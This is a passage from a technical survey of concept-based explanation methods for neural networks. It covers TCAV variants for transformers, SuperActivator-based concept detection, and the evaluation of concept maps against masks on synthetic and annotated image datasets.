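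$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,u_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector of token $i$, $d$ is the dimension of the queries and keys, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. After the attention step, a small network processes each token separately.

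### A projection and a sensitivity for each token

A CAV $v$ for a transformer layer can have the same length as one token's vector. The projection of token $i$ onto the CAV is $z_i \cdot v$, and it is large if the network detects the concept at that token. The token's sensitivity is the conceptual sensitivity computed from that token's activations alone:

$$D_i = \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial z_i}\cdot v$$

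As before, $h_k$ stands for the rest of the network, up to the logit of class $k$.

Suppose a film review classifier receives the sentence "Great cast, dull plot", and the concept is "praise". For simplicity, we leave out the comma and set the classification token's attention weights on the four words to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. The logit for "positive review" is twice the sum of each word's projection times its attention weight. If the attention weights stay fixed, the sensitivity at each word is twice its attention weight.

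| Word | Projection | Attention | Sensitivity | Sensitivity × attention | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| cast | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| dull | −2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | −2.0 |
| plot | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0 |

The projections mark "great", where the network detects praise. The sensitivities mark "dull", because the logit would rise fastest if that word became more like praise. Each word's effect on the prediction is its projection multiplied by its sensitivity, and neither column shows this alone. The last column lists these products, which sum to the logit of −1. In a real transformer, the attention weights depend on the activations, so the products don't give an exact breakdown.

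The two scores can also differ sharply after the last layer. A classifier of this kind uses only the classification token from that layer's output, so the sensitivity at every word or patch is exactly zero, however large the projections are.

### Weighting the sensitivity by attention

Eggen and colleagues multiply each token's sensitivity by the attention that the classification token pays to it, averaged over the layer's heads:

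$$S_i(x) = \bar\alpha_{\text{CLS},i}\; D_i(x), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(x)$$

The values $S_i$, laid out over the patches, form a heatmap for one image. Their average, $S(x)$, replaces the conceptual sensitivity in TCAV. The resulting class-level score, T-TCAV, is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Eggen and colleagues use attention weights because of a pattern they found across layers. Early in the network, the classification token attends to all patches about equally, while the sensitivity varies a lot from patch to patch. In deeper layers, the attention concentrates on a few patches and the sensitivity becomes more even. The researchers suggest that self-attention has by then spread information about the concept to patches that don't show it. The attention weights are meant to restore the contrast between patches.

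Weighting sensitivity by attention risks counting attention twice, because the gradient of the logit reaches a patch through the attention that later steps give it, so the sensitivity already reflects some of that attention. In the film review, "dull" has half of the total sensitivity but 74% of the total after weighting. The weighted average is positive (0.17), so T-TCAV would count this sentence as one where praise pushes towards "positive review", although the words together lowered the logit. TCAV has the same limitation.

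The image experiments covered four ImageNet classes: dalmatian, dog sled, fire engine and zebra. For each concept, Eggen and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers on the tokens of 120 images of the concept and 120 images of the other concepts. They repeated this 50 times with different negative examples and scored 200 images per class. The concept that seems most closely related to the class usually had the highest score in the deeper layers. Eggen and colleagues found that T-TCAV and TCAV gave different results on the same data, and they say neither can serve as ground truth.

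In a zebra photograph, the heatmap for "striped" has positive values on more of the relevant regions at layer 10 than at layer 5, but it also highlights more of the surroundings. For "dotted", the spots of one dalmatian have positive values, while those of another have partly negative values in the same layer. Eggen and colleagues describe this as an inconsistency. They attribute the variation in the T-TCAV scores to unstable CAVs, which may also contribute to this inconsistency.

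The concept "Siberian Husky" had low scores for the class "dog sled", and in the heatmap of one sled scene the relevant regions are mostly strongly negative. The authors suggest that the CAV may not contain enough information for the classification, or that it may represent something else common in the husky photographs. A third possibility is that distractors have reversed the sign. Because of the negative examples chosen, these CAVs also point away from the other concepts in the comparison as well as towards huskies, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that huskies count against "dog sled".

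Eggen and colleagues didn't compare the heatmaps with outlines of the concepts. Each heatmap has its own colour scale, so brightness can't be compared from one to another.

They didn't test concepts in text either, and note that good sets of text examples can take a lot of work to build. Their text experiments concern a separate method for scoring individual words, but they are relevant to using attention as a weight because they show that attention alone is a rough guide to which words matter. In a film-review classifier, masking the words that received the most attention from the classification token lowered the class output by an average of 0.134, compared with 0.070 for random words. Ranking the words by attention multiplied by its gradient increased the drop to 0.227.

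### Why the average over tokens is a poor test of presence

Projections can also be used to decide whether a concept is anywhere in an input. A common method averages them over all tokens, but the average can hide a few strong responses. For example, the projections in "Great cast, dull plot" average 0.5, the same as in a neutral five-word sentence with projections of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Their highest projections, 3 and 0.6, separate the two sentences easily.

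In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared tokens inside a concept's annotated region with tokens from inputs that lack the concept. In OpenSurfaces, a collection of photographs with labelled materials, only about 40% of the tokens inside the regions scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept, even at the best layer. The rest were hard to tell apart from tokens without the concept. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the map for "person" highlighted the same region as the map for "animal", although the photograph contained no person.

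Most images with a concept had at least one token above that percentile. This isn't enough to detect the concept, because by definition 2% of the tokens in images without it are also above the percentile. If those tokens were spread evenly across images, an image of 256 patches would have about five. A detection threshold has to be high enough that images without the concept rarely have even one token above it.

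Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens above such a threshold SuperActivators, and trace them to attention heads that are aligned with the concept. Such a head gives more weight to tokens with high projections and adds to the projection of the token it updates. If $s_i$ is the projection of token $i$, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are the strengths of these two effects, a simplified layer computes

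$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\gamma s_i s_j)}{\sum_m \exp(\gamma s_i s_m)}$$

Suppose eight of ten tokens have a projection of 0, one has 1 and one has 3, with $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 1$. After one layer, these projections become 0.40, 1.74 and 4.86. The gap between the lower two values grows by a factor of 1.34, and the gap between the upper two by 1.56. The upper gap grows more because the highest token attends mostly to itself. Goldberg and colleagues prove that every gap grows in this simplified model, and that gaps at the top grow faster when the attention-weighted projections are skewed towards high values. If the layer is repeated many times, attention concentrates on the extreme tokens and the differences between the high projections become small relative to their size, though real networks seem to stop before this happens.

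The theory assumes that the initial skew exists and doesn't explain where it comes from. But there is good evidence that the attention heads matter. Goldberg and colleagues removed them one after another, starting with those most aligned with a concept. In 80 of 83 concept-model pairs, this shrank the gap between the top tokens and typical ones more than removing heads in random order did.

### Detection results

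The method reports a concept if any token's projection exceeds the threshold. The table shows F1 scores for linear-classifier CAVs in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that accepts images and text. F1 combines the share of reported concepts that are present with the share of present concepts that the method reports, and it equals 1 for a perfect detector.

| Collection | Average projection | Classification token | Asking the model | Highest projection |
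|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, everyday photographs | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Broden (OpenSurfaces), materials | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Broden (Pascal), objects and parts | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| CLEVR, computer-generated shapes | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| PERSUADE, school essays | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan, software reviews | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions, online comments | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
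| iSarcasm, tweets | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Llama has no classification token for text, so the text rows in that column use the average of all the token vectors and a CAV learned from such averages. "Asking the model" means prompting it with a yes-or-no question about the concept. This comparison is a little unfair to prompting, since the other methods used labelled examples and had their layer and threshold tuned for each concept.

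Goldberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and other ways of finding the vector. Outside CLEVR and iSarcasm, the highest projection had the best average F1 in 47 of 48 combinations. On CLEVR it was best in six of eight and tied in one. On iSarcasm it was best in only one of eight, although its error bars overlapped with the best method's in four others.

The authors suspect that the poor iSarcasm results come from how they built the texts. They had GPT-4o embed each sarcastic tweet in literal sentences, and used a different prompt to expand the sincere versions. If the two prompts produced different styles, a score that summarises the whole text could reflect the difference in style rather than the sarcasm.

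Goldberg and colleagues varied the threshold to see how much of the upper tail is useful. Detection was usually best when only the top 5 to 10% of the tokens inside the concept's regions exceeded the threshold. Lower thresholds let in too many tokens from other inputs. A fixed cutoff at the top 10% beat the best alternative on seven of the eight collections, but on PERSUADE it scored 0.52 against the alternative's 0.55. The threshold therefore still needs checking on labelled examples of the same kind as the input being explained.

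### Localization results

The SuperActivators are too few to outline a concept. Most inputs had at most about one for every five tokens in the annotated region. To get a fuller map, Goldberg and colleagues averaged the vectors of each input's SuperActivators and used the average as a target in place of the CAV. They then applied nine attribution methods, such as LIME and integrated gradients, to find which parts of the input made its tokens similar to the target.

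With the ordinary CAV as the target, the maps' F1 scores, which measure overlap with the ground-truth mask, ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 on COCO and from 0.25 to 0.40 on PERSUADE, depending on the attribution method. For a single map, an F1 of 0.49 corresponds to an intersection over union of about 0.32. The local target matched or improved the F1 of all nine methods on both collections, and of 96% of the combinations tested on the six main collections.

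On CLEVR, the most accurate map needed no attribution method at all. The table gives the F1 scores for Llama and linear-classifier CAVs.

| Map on CLEVR | CAV as target | Local target |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of each token to the target | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| SHAP | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The first row is the plain projection map, which doesn't benefit from the local target. This case is easy because each picture contains one object, so "red" and "cube" have the same mask, and a map that locates the object gets a perfect score for both. In most combinations across all the collections, the attribution methods with a local target did better than plain similarity.

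These tests used only inputs that contained the concept and had at least one SuperActivator. They don't measure how often a map highlights part of an input when the concept is absent, and they leave out the inputs where detection failed.

Goldberg and colleagues also added and removed the highest-ranked tokens and recorded how the similarity to the target changed. Maps made with the local target did better for every method and collection. But the test measures changes in the concept signal, not in the model's answer. If each map was judged by its own target, the comparison may also favour whichever target's similarity score is easier to change by removing a few tokens.

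The evidence for text is limited because only two of the four text collections used by Goldberg and colleagues test localization against human judgements. Most public text collections, they point out, have labels only for whole texts. PERSUADE has passages that people marked as counterclaims or rebuttals. El Capitan has human topic labels for each sentence, so it tests localization only to the nearest sentence. In GoEmotions and iSarcasm, the marked passage is an original comment or tweet, and GPT-4o wrote the neutral sentences around it. A map could find that passage by responding to the change of writer, without detecting the emotion or sarcasm.

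### Why a bright patch may not contain the evidence

In the example with ten tokens, the eight tokens that started at zero had projections of 0.40 after one layer, although their own patches had not changed. They got some of the concept from the other two tokens, so a map drawn at the next layer would show a faint response across the whole image. As in a convolutional layer, the signal may have come from somewhere else in the image, but here a single layer can carry it all the way across.

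Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, used two models that process text and images together. They placed the text first so that it could influence the image tokens. The pictures showed simple coloured shapes. For each colour and shape, the concept vector was the average over objects with that property minus the average over all objects.

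A prompt to focus on shape increased the projections of the objects' patches onto their shape vectors, compared with a prompt that merely described the objects, and a prompt to focus on colour did the same for the colour vectors. The images were identical, so the text must have caused the difference. In such models, a concept map depends on both the image and the prompt, and a stronger response to "red" may reflect the prompt more than the colour in the image.

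Song and colleagues also found a direction that marked which object a question was about. Adding it to one object's patches and subtracting it from another's could switch the model's answer from one object to the other. The signals that text adds to image patches can therefore affect the output.

Some concept signals have no location in the image. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a 2025 study of the vision transformer DINO, examined where the model's concepts were active across 1.4 million images. It reports one concept that appears only on the classification token and hundreds that specialise in register tokens, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any image patch. A map over the patches would miss these concepts even when they are strongly active.

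Other concepts may exist only in the arrangement of several patches. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of traffic scenes that differed in one way, such as which of a truck's indicator lights was on. They trained linear classifiers on the average of all patch vectors, and then on separate averages for the left and right of the image.

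For the indicator lights, accuracy with the single average was close to chance throughout the image-processing part of the models. With separate averages, at a distance of five metres, two of the models reached about 85% and 73% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy. The patches together contained the information, but no single direction shared by all patches seemed to represent "left indicator on", so a CAV applied to one patch at a time would be unlikely to detect it. The presence of a pedestrian, by contrast, was easy to detect from the single average at short distances.

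### Whole objects and their parts

Researchers disagree about whether maps like those of Visual-TCAV and ConEx can work in transformers. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) argues that methods for discovering concepts in convolutional networks don't carry over easily. Those methods assume that channels respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears. A vision transformer mixes information from the whole image at every layer and makes its prediction from the classification token, so its patches don't form the same kind of map.

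The paper tested this with a method that matches concepts to language and can run on patch tokens. For four ImageNet classes, the maps looked more like general saliency maps than maps of particular parts. Concepts defined by colour or texture, such as "yellow peel", were easier to locate. The paper calls this a negative result. The method doesn't use CAVs, but mixing between patches would make it hard to locate concepts with them too.

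A patch still keeps its own content after mixing, because self-attention adds to its vector instead of replacing it. This may be why simple comparisons can still locate concepts. *ConceptAttention* (2025) uses such a comparison in transformers that generate images. The user names concepts such as "cat" and "sky", and the method gives each one a vector that collects information from the image patches without altering them. The dot products of this vector with each patch's output form the concept's map. The vector depends on the image, like the average of an input's SuperActivators, while a CAV is the same for every image.

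The conflicting results may depend more on whether the maps are supposed to find whole objects or their parts. *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) observes that patches within one object have very similar vectors, which helps represent the object but makes its parts hard to tell apart. A map for "bird" could then be accurate while the map for "beak" covers most of the bird. The Pascal images in Broden have outlines for both birds and beaks, but Goldberg and colleagues' localization tables average over all concepts. Separate scores for objects and parts would show how much of the disagreement this explains.

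## Tests with planted concepts whose location is known

Researchers generate images with a planted concept to avoid two problems with photographs. Someone has to outline the beak in a photograph before a map of "beak" can be scored, and a beak rarely appears without a bird around it. A program that draws a star records which pixels the star covers, and these pixels form the ground-truth mask. The program can also place the star independently of the rest of the picture, or draw the same picture without it. Researchers usually train the network on such images themselves, so they know which concepts could help it with its task.

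### Scoring a map against a mask

Recall is the share of the mask that the map marks, and precision is the share of the marked area that lies inside the mask. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap by the combined area, so it falls if the map misses part of the concept or marks areas outside it. All three measures need a threshold that splits the map into marked and unmarked cells.

Two other measures use the map's values directly. Write $M_i$ for the map's value in cell $i$, between 0 and 1, and $m_i$ for the mask, which is 1 inside the concept and 0 outside. Soft IoU is

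$$\text{soft IoU} = \frac{\sum_i M_i m_i}{\sum_i (M_i + m_i - M_i m_i)}$$

The balanced error gives errors inside and outside the mask equal weight. The simplest version averages the two mean squared errors:

$$E = \tfrac12\Big(\text{mean}_{\text{inside}}\,(1-M_i)^2 + \text{mean}_{\text{outside}}\,M_i^2\Big)$$

The balance matters because most concepts are small. If a concept fills 4 of 100 cells, a blank map has an ordinary mean squared error of only 0.04, but a balanced error of 0.5.

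The table gives scores for five maps of such a concept. For recall and IoU, a cell counts as marked if its value is at least 0.5.

| Map | Recall | IoU | Soft IoU | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept cell at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| The concept and 12 other cells at 1, the rest at 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| The concept at 1, the rest at 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.005 |
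| The concept at 0.5, the rest at 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Every cell at 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

The first map covers only a quarter of the concept and the second covers all of it, but they have the same IoU. The third has an almost perfect balanced error but a poor soft IoU, because values of 0.1 over 96 cells add up to 9.6, more than twice the concept's area. The last map has perfect recall even though it contains no information.

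All these measures use images that contain the concept, so they can't detect a map that has high values on every image. Researchers therefore also take images without the concept and average the map over all cells, which should give a result close to 0. A blank map also gets 0, so this measure is useful only alongside one of the others.

### Small shapes inside a large one

Lucieri and colleagues created the Simple Concept DataBase (SCDB) to test their Concept Localization Maps. They modelled it on skin lesions, where the signs a doctor looks for can overlap. In each image, a large shape of random size, colour and rotation on a black background represents the lesion. Smaller, semi-transparent shapes inside it represent the signs of disease, and more shapes outside it serve as distractions.

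The small shapes make up ten annotated concepts. Combinations of eight of them determine the image's class. For example, a hexagon with a star puts the image in the first class, and a pentagon with a tripod puts it in the second. The other two concepts, a cross and a line, appear at random regardless of class.

Lucieri and colleagues used 7,500 images to train and test VGG16, ResNet50 and SE-ResNeXt-50, a more complex relative of ResNet50. The networks classified 94 to 98% of the test images correctly. The researchers used another 6,000 images to learn the concepts. To score a map, they marked its brightest 2% of pixels and compared them with the mask. They scored maps for every validation image that contained the concept, even if the concept classifier had missed it.

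The perturbation version, p-CLM, which hides parts of the image with a black square, beat both gradient versions on all three networks. With SE-ResNeXt-50, its recall averaged above 60% over the ten concepts (the best average was 68%) and exceeded 80% for most concepts relevant to the classes. Higher recall for relevant concepts is expected, since recognizing crosses and lines would not help the network classify the images.

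These results are far above chance, because marking a random 2% of the pixels would give a recall of 2%. But recall leaves out everything that the map marks by mistake, and p-CLM's best average IoU was only 26%. For a single map, the measures are linked by

$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{recall}} - 1$$

A recall of 0.68 and an IoU of 0.26 imply a precision of about 0.30, so about 70% of the marked pixels lie outside the mask. Averages over many maps don't follow the formula exactly, but the true figure is probably similar.

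The scoring explains part of this. The 2% rule doesn't adjust for the size of the shape, so if a mask covers 1% of the image, even a perfect map can't have a precision above 50%. The black square is 30 pixels wide, and every pixel that shares a square with the shape gets some of the credit, so the map spreads beyond the shape's edges.

The masks are also loose, because each one is the smallest circle around the shape. An equilateral triangle fills only 41% of its circle, so a map that traced the triangle exactly would have a recall of 0.41. This penalises the sparse gradient maps more than the blurry maps from p-CLM, so the recall figures may overstate the gap between the methods. Lucieri and colleagues call IoU an imperfect measure for maps this sparse or coarse.

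The test also can't detect false alarms. It uses only images that contain the concept, and the 2% rule would mark something in any image.

Every version of the maps scored better on the more complex networks, and Lucieri and colleagues conclude that SE-ResNeXt-50 represents the concepts most accurately. But their concept classifiers were less accurate on the more complex networks, at 85.7% for VGG16, 81.1% for ResNet50 and 72.8% for SE-ResNeXt-50. Lucieri and colleagues describe these numbers as favouring the complex networks, so the columns may be mislabelled. If the numbers are right, the network whose activations separated the concepts worst produced the best maps, and map quality is a poor guide to how well a network encodes a concept.

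### Lettered squares on photographs

De Santis and colleagues planted their concepts in real photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They added a tag, a letter in a coloured square, with a random size and position: a "C" in cyan for cucumbers, a "T" in magenta for taxis and a "Z" in purple for zebras. They then trained five small networks on versions of the collection in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the photographs had tags. (How the tags' attributions compare with the networks' accuracy and with TCAV scores belongs with the other class-level comparisons.)

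The mask test used the network trained with a tag on every photograph. For each tag, De Santis and colleagues took 200 test images with the tag and 200 images of the same classes without it. They drew Visual-TCAV's concept maps at the last three convolutional layers, which have grids of 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 cells, and averaged the scores over the layers.

They also shrank the masks to each layer's grid, so that enlarging the map wouldn't lower the scores. The test therefore measures whether the map highlights the right cells, not how sharply the finished heat map outlines the tag. It also can't separate the letter from its coloured square, because the two share a mask, as "red" and "cube" do in CLEVR pictures with a single object. A map for "T" may therefore show where the magenta is instead of the letter.

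The soft IoU was 0.43 for "C", 0.45 for "T" and 0 for "Z". The balanced errors for "C" and "T" were low, at 0.045 and 0.043, even though their soft IoUs look mediocre. If De Santis and colleagues calculated the balanced error as above, these values mean that the average brightness inside the tag was at least 0.7. A soft IoU of about 0.43 then implies that the brightness outside the tag added up to roughly 0.6 to 1.3 times the tag's area. So a typical map was bright on the tag and had a halo of about the tag's size. Some halo is expected, because the receptive fields of neighbouring cells overlap the tag.

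The score for "Z" is 0 for a different reason. This network had learned to recognise the "T" and the "C" and classified every other image as a zebra, with or without a "Z". A blank map is the right result for a concept the network doesn't detect, even though it gets the worst possible soft IoU. De Santis and colleagues therefore leave "Z" out when they compare ways of scaling the map.

The choice of negative examples probably also helped make the map blank. The positive examples for "Z" were random images with a "Z", while the negative examples were photographs of the three classes with one of the other tags. If the network responds to "C" and "T" but not to "Z", subtracting the average for the negative examples from the average for the positive ones gives mostly negative weights. In a layer without negative activations, the raw map is then below zero almost everywhere, and the cut-off at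 zero removes it. With untagged photographs as negative examples, the map for this unlearned tag might have been noisy instead of blank.

### Why each image should not have its own scale

De Santis and colleagues compared four ways of scaling the maps. Three use fixed bounds for each concept but differ in how they summarise the example maps. The fourth stretches each map separately. The table gives the results for "C" and "T", in that order.

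| Scaling | Soft IoU | Balanced error | Mean activation without the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraharmonic mean (Visual-TCAV's default) | 0.43, 0.45 | 0.045, 0.043 | 0.003, 0.001 |
| Maximum | 0.46, 0.44 | 0.050, 0.058 | 0.0001, 0.0003 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.25, 0.27 | 0.106, 0.098 | 0.034, 0.017 |
| Each image separately | 0.40, 0.41 | 0.042, 0.045 | 0.44, 0.27 |

On images with the tag, scaling each image separately looks competitive, and it has the lowest balanced error for "C". The brightest cell is usually on the tag, and scaling raises it to full brightness. On images without the tag, scaling also raises the largest of many weak responses to full brightness.

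Suppose an image with the tag has raw values of 0, 0, 6 and 1 in four cells. Scaling the image separately gives 0, 0, 1 and 0.17, and fixed bounds of 0.5 and 4.5 give almost the same result, 0, 0, 1 and 0.125. Now suppose an image without the tag has values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. Separate scaling gives 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, an average of 0.5, while the fixed bounds give 0 in every cell. A researcher who tested only images with the tag would have no reason to reject separate scaling.

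The stricter of the other two variants uses the maximum, which raises the bounds and leaves fewer cells bright. The other uses the ordinary mean, which lowers the upper bound and lets moderate responses reach full brightness.

The activation without the tag is low partly because the lower bound comes from the negative examples, which were also photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. The result might be weaker on other kinds of photograph.

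### Vectors that encode a position

Planted concepts can also help test whether the CAV itself encodes a location. Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called Elements for this and related questions. Each picture contains four elements, and each element has a colour, a shape and a texture. Every combination of two or three of these concepts, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", has its own class, so a network has to encode the concepts to be accurate. A six-layer convolutional network reached 99.98% accuracy on validation images. Generating a picture takes 0.004 seconds, so researchers can make a new set of examples for each question.

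To create position-dependent CAVs, Nicolson and colleagues restricted the positive examples to elements on one side of the picture. They then computed each CAV's spatial norms, the length of the list of weights that belongs to each cell:

$$n_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_c v_{ijc}^2}$$

A cell with a norm near zero contributes almost nothing to the conceptual sensitivity. When red elements appeared on only one side, the norms were high on that side and low on the other. When red elements could appear on either side, the norms averaged over repeated training runs were even. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet behaved the same way when the researchers greyed out either the middle or the edges of striped photographs.

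The next experiment tested whether a network's sensitivity to a concept can also depend on the concept's position. Nicolson and colleagues added classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the TCAV scores for "striped" and "striped left" were high, while those for "striped right" often did not differ significantly from the scores of random CAVs. The network's sensitivity to stripes therefore depended on where they were. A vision transformer showed a similar but much smaller difference.

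Pooling removes information about position from a CAV. On the network with the position-dependent classes, a concept map drawn with a pooled "striped left" CAV would mark stripes on both sides of the image. The map would correctly show where stripes are detected, even though only the stripes on the left should count towards "striped triangles on the left". Visual-TCAV's attribution could still differ between the two sides, since it computes the evidence for the class separately in each cell.

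For a concept that can appear anywhere, pooling mostly removes noise. With unrestricted examples, the norms were even only when averaged across CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues found that each individual CAV for "striped" in the ResNet-50 had its own patchy pattern, which changed with the random photographs used as negative examples. A map from one unpooled CAV could therefore be brighter in some places for reasons unrelated to the picture. On annotated photographs, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that more of the map fell inside the objects' outlines when the vectors were pooled.

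Balancing the examples may not make a vector even across the image. In Nicolson and colleagues' work on skin photographs, the CAVs for "dark borders" had their highest norms along the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the concept classifiers more accurate but changed the norms only slightly.

Elements also shows how a vector can represent the wrong concept. In one version, triangles were the only shape that could be red, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar. The TCAV score of "red" for the class "striped triangles" was then high, although the class does not depend on colour. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think the network is unlikely to have relied on red. A map drawn with the "red" vector might highlight blue triangles as well as red ones.

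### When the map and the mask disagree

A mask shows where the concept is, which may differ from where the network gets its evidence for it. For example, a map for "star" on an SCDB image might also mark a nearby hexagon. The two shapes together indicate the first class, so the layer may represent them in similar ways, and the concept score may depend on the hexagon. In that case the map is right about the network, but it would be marked wrong when compared with the mask. Alternatively, the map may have spread from the star to its surroundings, which would be an error.

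In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a version of VGG16 on ImageNet in which the last feature maps have 14 rows. They permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the lower nine rows to the rest of the network, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, can't influence the output, and any highlighting there is an error. The correct class was still among the network's top five for 87% of images. Grad-CAM and related methods nevertheless highlighted objects in the bottom 54 rows. Most of these methods multiply each channel by a single weight for the whole image, so a channel that supports the class in the upper part of the picture also lights up in the lower part.

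These maps are for a class, and how the result applies to concept maps depends on whether a concept map is read as showing detection or attribution. A position-by-position concept map also uses one weight per channel, so it would mark stripes in the disconnected rows. That is accurate for detection, because the layer does compute those activations. Visual-TCAV's attribution for those cells should be zero, because their gradients are zero.

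In the same network, the rest of the network does not use 64% of the rows of cells, but only 24% of the pixels have no influence on the prediction, because the receptive fields of the remaining cells extend further down. An object below these cells but within their receptive fields can therefore affect the prediction through cells that lie above it. Even a correct map of what the network uses may then mark cells outside the object's mask.

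There is also evidence that networks use pixels outside the mask. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) studied models that first predict concepts and then predict the class from those concepts alone. Their synthetic images had a triangle or a square at each fixed position, and the shape at one position gave no information about the others. The models learned to predict every shape perfectly. The researchers then left one shape's region untouched and searched for the changes elsewhere that most affected its prediction. With seven layers, such changes could shift the predicted probability by more than 0.9 on average, and by at least 0.4 even in the best case.

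Worst-case changes are unlike anything in an ordinary picture, so Raman and colleagues' results for simple masking are more relevant here. The table shows the average change in a concept's predicted probability when the researchers blacked out that concept's shape or a different shape. CEM and ProbCBM are newer designs that represent each concept by a vector.

| Model, synthetic images | Own shape hidden | Another shape hidden |
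|---|---|---|
| Standard, seven layers | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| CEM | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| ProbCBM | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The standard model depended mostly on the right shape. The other two were just as accurate, but they depended on unrelated shapes almost as much as on the right one, although the unrelated shapes carried no information. Some of the change may have occurred because a black patch is itself unusual. In photographs, where the surroundings do carry information, the standard model had the same problem. When Raman and colleagues covered the named part of a bird, the prediction changed by 0.113, compared with 0.107 when they covered a different part. The model could apparently infer the colour of the tail from the head or body.

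These models learn from concept labels, while a CAV is fitted to a network trained for something else, so their numbers don't apply to CAVs. But a CAV's concept score can depend on context in the same way, and analysts can test for this. If a map for "star" marks a hexagon, the analyst can have the program redraw the picture without the hexagon, then recompute the concept score. If the score falls from 5 to 3, it depended on the hexagon and the pixel map correctly marked it, but if the score stays at 5, the map is wrong. Redrawing the picture also avoids the side effects of covering the hexagon with a black patch. Testing whether the class output depends on the concept requires removing the concept and observing the output, as researchers can do with the computer-generated birds of the FunnyBirds collection.

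Neither Lucieri and colleagues nor De Santis and colleagues report such a check for their mask tests, so a low IoU score could come from an error in the network, the vector or the map. A high score is easier to interpret, provided the maps stay dark on images without the concept, because an error in any of the three would usually lower it.

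## Tests on photographs with human annotations

Tests on photographs depend on what people have marked in them, because photographs lack the exact outlines that a drawing program records. Annotators label only the whole picture in some collections, mark a point on each body part in others, and outline whole objects in others. Researchers also use different definitions of a correct map, so percentages from different studies can't be ranked against each other.

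### Faces judged by eye

Lucieri and colleagues tried their Concept Localization Maps on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "lipstick". They trained an SE-ResNeXt-50 to classify the faces as male or female, with 98.6% accuracy, and learned CAVs for the attributes from its activations. CelebA does not mark where the attributes appear in the photographs, so they judged the maps by eye and could not score them.

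For "lipstick", the perturbation version, which hides parts of the image, marked the lips reliably. The gradient version often marked the cheeks as well. These extra marks probably come from the gradient method rather than from the CAV having picked up other make-up that people often wear with lipstick. Both versions explain the same CAV, and hiding the cheeks apparently made little difference to the concept score.

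The perturbation maps for "bald" were almost perfect on bald heads, but the concept classifier often classified hats as baldness, and the maps for "hat" were poor. The gradient version consistently failed to locate baldness. The concept classifiers for facial hair were all more than 80% accurate, but the maps for "goatee" and "moustache" rarely distinguished the two, and the maps for "sideburns" marked any beard. A concept classifier can therefore be fairly accurate without representing the part of the face its name refers to. A few maps can reveal this problem but can't show how common it is.

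### Outlines of whole objects

Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. ConEx reached a mean IoU of 0.76 with ResNet50, 0.72 with DenseNet121 and 0.74 with ConvNeXt. The best of the five saliency methods in the comparison, which is related to integrated gradients and doesn't use concepts, reached 0.75, 0.69 and 0.72 on the same networks. Grad-CAM scored between 0.58 and 0.60.

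These numbers are weak evidence of whether ConEx can locate a concept. The outlines mark whole objects, and Elisha and colleagues scored the map that sums all of a class's concepts. A map for "yellow beak" that spread over the entire bird might make the sum fit the bird's outline better than a map that stayed on the beak. ConEx had also discarded candidate concepts that overlapped poorly with the object, which probably helped its score. Elisha and colleagues conclude that their concepts align well with meaningful parts of objects, but they didn't score any part separately.

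### Points on the bodies of birds

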